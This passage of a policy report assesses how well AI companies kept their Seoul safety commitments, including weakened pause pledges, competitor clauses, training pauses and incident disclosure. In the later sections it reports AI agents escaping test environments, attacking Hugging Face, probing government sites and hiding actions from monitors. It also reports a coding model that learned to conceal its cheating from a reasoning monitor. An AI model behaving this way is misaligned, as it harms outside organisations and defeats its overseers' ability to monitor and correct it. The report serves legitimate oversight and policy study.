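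Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early, much as the early results on Responsible Care partly reflected which firms joined.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Google and Amazon each earned one.

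The method counts silence as failure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that did nothing. Secrecy can also be sensible, because a detailed account of the defenses might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three measures, at least one company disclosed something. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment may hardly apply to them.

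The scoring is lenient in other places. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because the eight companies that make no such models got the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they already have commercial reasons to advertise.

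The companies did less on commitments they had little to gain from publicizing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given real authority to their trust and safety teams. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

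The scores therefore measure how well each company documented keeping the letter of its promises, but cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed. Their automated search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for things it had already done. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and especially what they would not have done otherwise.

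### Who published a framework, and how good are they?

It is easy to check which companies have kept their Seoul commitment to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarized its existing rules without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Zhu still counted 12 companies with published frameworks in September 2026.

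The promise probably influenced some companies. xAI posted a draft framework on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, which looks like an effort to meet the deadline. But the promise cannot be the reason for all the frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

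Having a framework is also the least demanding part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent, and gave firm wording such as "we will" more credit than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best existing passage on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could score much higher by adopting what others have already written.

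These scores look worse than they are in one way, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They also cover only what companies wrote. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, while a company that ignored a detailed one would score well. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public report on a model and its tests, although its framework promised to share test results. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.)

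Some of the weak points matter a great deal for the Seoul promise. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Responsible Care had a similar flaw. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a vague promise.

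Independent checking was also scarce. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

The signatories had also promised to explain later changes to their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions with what each company said publicly about the revision, and found 392 significant changes in the eight revisions that came with some explanation. Someone who read only the explanations could not have fully identified 64 percent of those changes, and for 30 percent would not have learned that anything of that general kind had changed. Most of the changes to existing commitments loosened them.

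Those percentages are approximate, because a language model did the first round of classification and no second person classified the changes independently of Zhu. In the Seoul text, developers promised to give reasons but not to list every change, so an incomplete explanation may also be enough to satisfy it. xAI has less of an excuse, because it published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu examined.

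### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an index in July 2026 that assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3. Besides company documents, they used safety benchmarks, news reports, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

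Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, against fixed standards and not on a curve. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. A company's grade in each area is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average across the six areas. The table combines these results with each company's record on the Seoul commitments:

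| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Has a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
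| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its grade. Alibaba Cloud never signed but scored higher overall than xAI and Mistral, which did. The four highest-scoring companies all signed, but they might have done as well without signing. None of the nine companies got more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

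The index comes closer to measuring conduct than the other studies do, though it still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute cannot verify what they report, and self-reporting can mislead. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI as one of two companies that have put most of their frameworks into practice, based on the companies' own survey answers. Reviewers in 2026 found that xAI's procedures did not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

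The choice of indicators also affects the results. One is adherence to the Seoul commitments, which gives signatories a slight advantage. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. A company that takes safety seriously but disagrees with that policy would lose credit.

The institute publishes a new edition about every six months, so it can at least track changes over time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 edition, partly because it had published a more detailed framework. But the institute notes that Meta and others did this as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, and it can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. Improvements since then are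 weak evidence that voluntary promises work, because the companies no longer had a free choice.

### Have the promises steadied the field?

None of these studies was designed to answer that question. An AI version of King and Lenox's study would need a common record of harm or near misses from before and after the promises, and enough companies that had not signed, but neither exists.

If signing and publishing are any indication, the field does not meet Emery and Trist's condition that every member must hold the value. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral and Zhipu have signed but not published the safety frameworks they promised.

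In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only on the condition that other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company offered to go first. Companies might be more willing to do so if the promises had given rivals the trust that an assurance problem calls for.

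In Seoul, the same two companies had promised to stop without any such condition. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the Seoul promise applies only when a company cannot bring a model's risk below its own threshold, while a general pause would also stop work that the company considers safe. Still, after two years of published frameworks, the companies did not seem to trust their rivals enough to pause without verification.

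## Why have some safety norms weakened?

In Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to stop work on a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold they had set themselves. Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months earlier, but in February 2026 it made stopping depend largely on what its rivals do. OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. Both companies gave reasons for these changes, and some of their other changes fixed rules that had worked badly.

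### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could build a more capable model before it could meet the safety requirements for that model, it would stop scaling up or delay the release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

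According to a footnote, Anthropic would judge how much danger its models added as if other companies' language models did not exist. A catastrophic risk from those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. The aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

By May 2025 at the latest, Anthropic had qualified this principle. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would still pause training if a model was becoming too capable for the security in place. But another footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

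Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. The table shows how three of the rules changed:

| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
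|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause scaling or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model; pause training if security is inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| A rival lacks such safeguards | No excuse for Anthropic | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic may proceed, with approval from its board and trust if rivals' risks are a major reason |
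| AI can dramatically speed up AI research | Safeguards to be defined later | Protection against theft by states, at a minimum | Similar protection recommended for the industry; Anthropic plans research toward very strong security |

Anthropic kept part of its pause commitment in an appendix. It will delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. But it does not commit to delaying when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the most likely situation in a close race among several companies.

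If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on changes to the policy, must approve. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 still had an appendix on competitors.

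### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

Other parts had gone less well. Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

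Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly and increasingly put competitiveness first. The company doubted that it could meet the requirements for more advanced models alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

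The old rules also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project. A model that crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but a rule that tempts a company to misread its own tests is flawed.

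### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's central argument is that a careful developer that pauses by itself may leave the world less safe. Set out in steps, with one comparison that the company leaves implicit, it runs as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will carry on.
3. The careful developer will then fall behind and lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
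4. By staying at the frontier, it would reduce the danger by more than its own models add.
5. Pausing alone would therefore make the world less safe, so a company should not promise to do it.

One company's share of the danger can be large, even though the total almost certainly depends on every company. Suppose a rival's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second model has the same chance and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 19 percent, almost double. The increase is smaller when the risks overlap, as when a terrorist who can already use the rival's model gains little from another. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore more persuasive for misuse than for loss of control, where each company's model can fail independently of the others.

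Whether rivals would continue if one company paused is an empirical question. Some critics of racing argue that it makes opponents race too. If so, a pause might encourage restraint. Anthropic's account that rivals copied its first policy gives this a little support, but publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model. Gallagher, who is very critical of Anthropic's revision, agrees that a company that pauses alone will always be at a disadvantage. She thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and she wants standards that the companies do not write for themselves.

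How far a company would fall behind is also an empirical question, and it depends on how long the company stops. A pause of a few weeks might barely set it back, and Anthropic reports that it put its existing higher-level safeguards in place at reasonable cost. A company that had to wait for security that nobody yet knows how to build could be stopped for years. The argument is much stronger against that kind of pause than against a short one.

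Whether Anthropic's contributions outweigh the danger its models add is also an empirical question, and it is the hardest part to check. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not accept commitments that hurt returns. A company that depends on such funding has a strong financial reason to believe that its presence at the frontier is good for the world. The belief may still be true, but the company is a poor judge of it. Requiring approval from the board and trust only partly addresses this problem, because both are still tied to Anthropic.

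There is very little direct evidence on any of these empirical claims. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen".

Even if all of these claims are true, they don't fully support the argument's last step, because a promise affects rivals before anyone has to keep it. If a developer is known to be committed to pausing whatever its rivals do, others have some reason to believe that restraint is possible, and withdrawing the promise removes that reason. But a company misleads people if it leaves in place a promise it no longer intends to keep. Anthropic could have promised a limited pause, long enough for rivals and governments to respond but short enough that it could still compete. That would have addressed much of its objection while keeping some of the promise's value.

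### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's revision came ten months before Anthropic's. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after taking safeguards into account. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is less of a loosening than it sounds, because the previous version's risk score also took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if it was well enough protected.

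The competitor clause is a clearer case of weakening. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

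OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which didn't require the company to stay safer than the rival. OpenAI gave a similar reason, which was that a rival's release could raise the background risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The day after the framework's date, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgment. If the group concluded that a careless rival had already created most of the danger, it could presumably accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing anything.

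### Which changes were corrections?

One way to tell whether a weaker safety norm is a correction or an erosion is to ask whether the company would have wanted the change if it had no competitors. For example, Anthropic used to repeat its full tests after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. The new rule is looser, but a company with no rivals might well have made the same change.

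OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is harder to classify. A narrower framework can be easier to apply, but OpenAI also released itself from a test it had promised to run. Its 2023 framework had covered the risk that models could manipulate people. OpenAI dropped this category because its revised framework covers only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Critics cited by Fortune objected that testing for disinformation had become voluntary.

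AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is harsh about the new framework overall but still judges it clearly better than the old one. It calls the structure more sensible and praises the attention to models that might act against their developers' intentions while in use inside the company.

By the same test, competitor clauses are not corrections, since a company without competitors would not need one. Anthropic's change to its pause promise is only partly a correction. The ambiguity of the thresholds was a defect, and Karnofsky's account suggests that the threat of a pause made them harder to judge honestly. But ambiguity is a reason to write better thresholds or to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, and Anthropic says it had been doing the latter.

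The risk that Anthropic could not meet the higher requirements is an even weaker reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The company made that commitment in 2023 for exactly this situation, in which it could build a model but could not yet make it safe. The difficulty of the safeguards therefore justifies the change only if pausing while competitors continue does more harm than good.

### The review of July 2026

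WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short introduction to a radio interview, reports on the Future of Life Institute's index, in which outside experts graded nine companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

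Only five of the nine companies had a safety framework to weaken, and the finding covers all of those except xAI.

The institute presents the finding as the view of its reviewers, but its detailed discussion attributes the criticism of OpenAI, Google and Meta to only one of them. This reviewer judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. These are one expert's judgments, and they don't include a count of how many promises changed or a measure of how much. The finding is easier to check for Anthropic and OpenAI, where the old and new wording supports it.

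Anthropic published a long explanation on the day its new policy took effect, so WBUR's introduction is unfair to it in saying that the companies "quietly" backed away. OpenAI also described its competitor clause in its own announcement. But Zhu's study of revised frameworks found that such explanations often leave out a large share of what changed.

The institute sent companies its 35-question survey on April 20, before the experts began grading, so the five sets of answers it received are not replies to the finding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) includes a reply from Mistral, which came last in the index. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that release open models, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. Mistral did not address the pause promises and had no framework in which to make one.

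Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share this concern. The institute kept individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. But the panel still gave Anthropic's weakened framework the highest grade of the nine, and Meta's overall grade rose, so the panel was not simply punishing companies for retreating.

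### When the written rule stays the same

Companies can also weaken a norm without changing its text, by finding reasons it does not apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company.

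According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. OpenAI's critics have the better reading, because the requirement itself has no such condition, though the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support by mentioning such autonomy when describing the risk.

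Google's case is less clear. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had carried out further safety evaluations.

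A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public report was a week late, though Google may well have done the testing on time.

xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline set in Seoul. (The draft it had posted for the deadline consisted largely of placeholders.) In the full version, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit. Gallagher doubts the excuse, since a dishonest model may be harder to control when it writes and runs code.

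The evidence of shortened testing is weaker. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for its safety reviews since GPT-4. One possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI's framework relies more on automated tests to keep up with frequent releases. Faster tests could find as much as slower ones did, but the length of a review doesn't show whether they do.

OpenAI has disclosed that outside testing of a model for dangers "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This probably didn't breach the company's framework, which promises outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and the testing is feasible. The Future of Life Institute notes that no other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

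We know least about whether company leaders have overridden safety warnings. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but that does not show that they have released a model the group considered unsafe. The institute's reviewers found gaps between several companies' policies and how they treated people who raised concerns. They cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and complaints alleging retaliation at Google DeepMind. If employees are afraid to speak, outsiders are unlikely to learn of a warning that leaders ignored.

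### Did one relaxation lead to the next?

Competitor clauses could in principle lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose two companies each promise full safeguards unless a rival with a similar model has weaker ones, and a third company has promised nothing. When the third releases a poorly protected model, one of the others relaxes its safeguards without breaking its promise. That gives the remaining company a further reason to do the same.

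How far safeguards would fall depends on the wording of each company's policy. If every company had OpenAI's clause and obeyed it, each would stay at least slightly safer than the careless newcomer, whose safeguards would in effect set the minimum for all of them. Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no such minimum. Companies might also start a chain of reductions by mistake, because they cannot easily see how well a rival's model is protected.

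A conditional promise can also strengthen safeguards. For example, Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them have contained the risk. But a single careless competitor cancels that obligation. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four were careful. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they were.

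The record so far does not show a chain of this kind. When OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025, it described what a rival might do and did not claim that one had already released an unprotected model. Anthropic said much the same in 2026. Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused OpenAI's clause, which was ten months older, though one of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewer's comments on Google and Meta do not establish whether those companies made their changes before or after Anthropic's retreat.

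Imitation is a more plausible link. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which risks to track. Companies that borrow one another's procedures may borrow exceptions too, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it did.

Shared competitive pressure explains more of the weakening than imitation does. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The companies that stretched their rules in practice were also trying to release models, and none cited a rival's weak safeguards as a defense. OpenAI called its rule ambiguous, Google relied on earlier tests, and xAI said its limit did not cover coding models.

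The same laws can also produce similar changes at different companies. Shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Having separate documents may make it easier for a company to loosen its voluntary promises without changing its legal obligations.

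Developers' expectations about their rivals still influenced their own policies. Anthropic loosened its promise partly because it thought others were likely to go ahead without strong safeguards. Such expectations can weaken a norm before anyone has broken it. OpenAI has promised to announce any decision to relax its safeguards because a rival has done so. That announcement would help outsiders notice the change, but it would also help a competitor confirm that the condition for relaxing its own safeguards had been met.

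## Which safety norms have lasted, and why?

Some safety practices have lasted despite competition. Several developers still test their models for biological and cyber dangers before release, publish the results, and add safeguards when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. Some avoid penalizing what their models write while reasoning. Since the summer of 2026, some have also reported break-ins by their own models.

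People may keep up a practice because they believe in it, but also because it requires little sacrifice, helps the company or protects its reputation. The best test of values is therefore a case that requires a large sacrifice. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms stand out as examples.

### Testing models and publishing the results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. The card described how outside experts had tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do similar testing, but the practice never became universal. The Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in July 2025 and found that only these three reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. xAI has released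 a model without a system card, as OpenAI had done in April 2025 with GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

Low cost probably explains much of why some safety norms have lasted. Companies can rerun automated tests cheaply, and a system card also advertises what a model can do. Controlled trials with human novices cost far more and are much rarer.

Tests of hacking ability are also useful commercially. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cyber risk. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already testing Aardvark, a tool that helps software developers find security gaps. Aardvark's users want the same skill that makes a model dangerous, so OpenAI would have reason to measure that skill even if it did not care about the danger.

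### Adding safeguards before the danger is certain

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological misuse when it released ChatGPT Agent that July. Neither company had to withhold its model, which made the precautions less burdensome.

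A precaution is a greater burden when it interrupts development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI explained that a model at this level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development, so OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

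### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown on August 18. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

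The company's two reasons were the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

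The timing was also awkward. In the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) notes that some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing or a cover for a training run that was going badly. As 刘 points out, outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would delay later ones. OpenAI was therefore giving up future progress more than current income. It also had a selfish reason to act, since a model that can break out of a research system threatens OpenAI's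 own network and may expose it to claims from victims.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the pause. But OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more work on alignment.

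OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause. In the meantime, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Abandoning a run is expensive, but a company would also abandon one that was failing. An outside evaluator could help determine whether this run was failing by comparing its results before the incident with OpenAI's forecasts. If they matched, poor performance would be a much less likely reason for abandoning the run.

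OpenAI's behavior earlier in the year makes an explanation based only on values less convincing. In February, it had found a reading of its framework that did not require certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. By August, it was describing an approach that went beyond that framework. The obvious difference is that its models had attacked another company in between. The attack may have changed what OpenAI's leaders believed about the danger, or made them afraid of another scandal.

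Still, OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). This is evidence that a developer can pause without an agreement. But both pauses were short, and a company willing to pause alone for two weeks may not be willing to do so for a year.

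### Disclosing incidents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed unauthorized actions by their models. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, according to Reuters.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and at first disclosed three incidents. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. It also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it did not consider essential.

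Those two companies might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet, so fear of being caught explains its disclosure less well than it explains, say, publishing a system card on time. Reputation may still have mattered. OpenAI had already disclosed a worse incident, so Anthropic could expect less blame for admitting its own, and much more blame if an employee later revealed a cover-up.

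Disclosure also remains incomplete. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote, although the company had warned federal agencies about other incidents.

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. Reuters reports that the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the two groups had not verified this.

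A few months is too short to call incident disclosure a lasting norm. It is also hard to tell which developers fail to follow it, because one that reports nothing may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or hidden them. New legal duties to report some incidents will make future disclosures weaker evidence of developers' values.

### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. On hard problems they often need this text as a kind of working memory, so someone who reads it may catch a model planning to cheat. But if developers penalize the model whenever it writes about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

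When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it explained that it could not train the model's reasoning to follow company policy or please users if it wanted the text to reveal what the model was thinking. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of such training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. When they penalized a coding model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

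That July, about 40 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety. Developers could lose it by training on the reasoning directly, by rewarding only results for so long that the text drifts from ordinary language, or by building models that reason without words. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding how to train and release models, but these recommendations did not bind the researchers' employers.

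Not every developer has avoided rewarding or penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model, released in January 2025, one stage of training rewarded harmlessness in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. The report came out six months before the joint paper and may not reflect what DeepSeek does now.

Developers have given up little so far to follow the norm of keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of the reasoning, so the original text did not need to be polite. Readable reasoning also helps developers find faults in their own models, and OpenAI's new monitoring system examines it. If models that reason without words turn out to be much more capable, developers would have to give up performance to keep the reasoning readable. Those who kept it readable only because doing so was useful and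 easy would then have little reason to continue.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows the norm, because they cannot see what the developer rewards in training. They know how DeepSeek trained R1 because the company described it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

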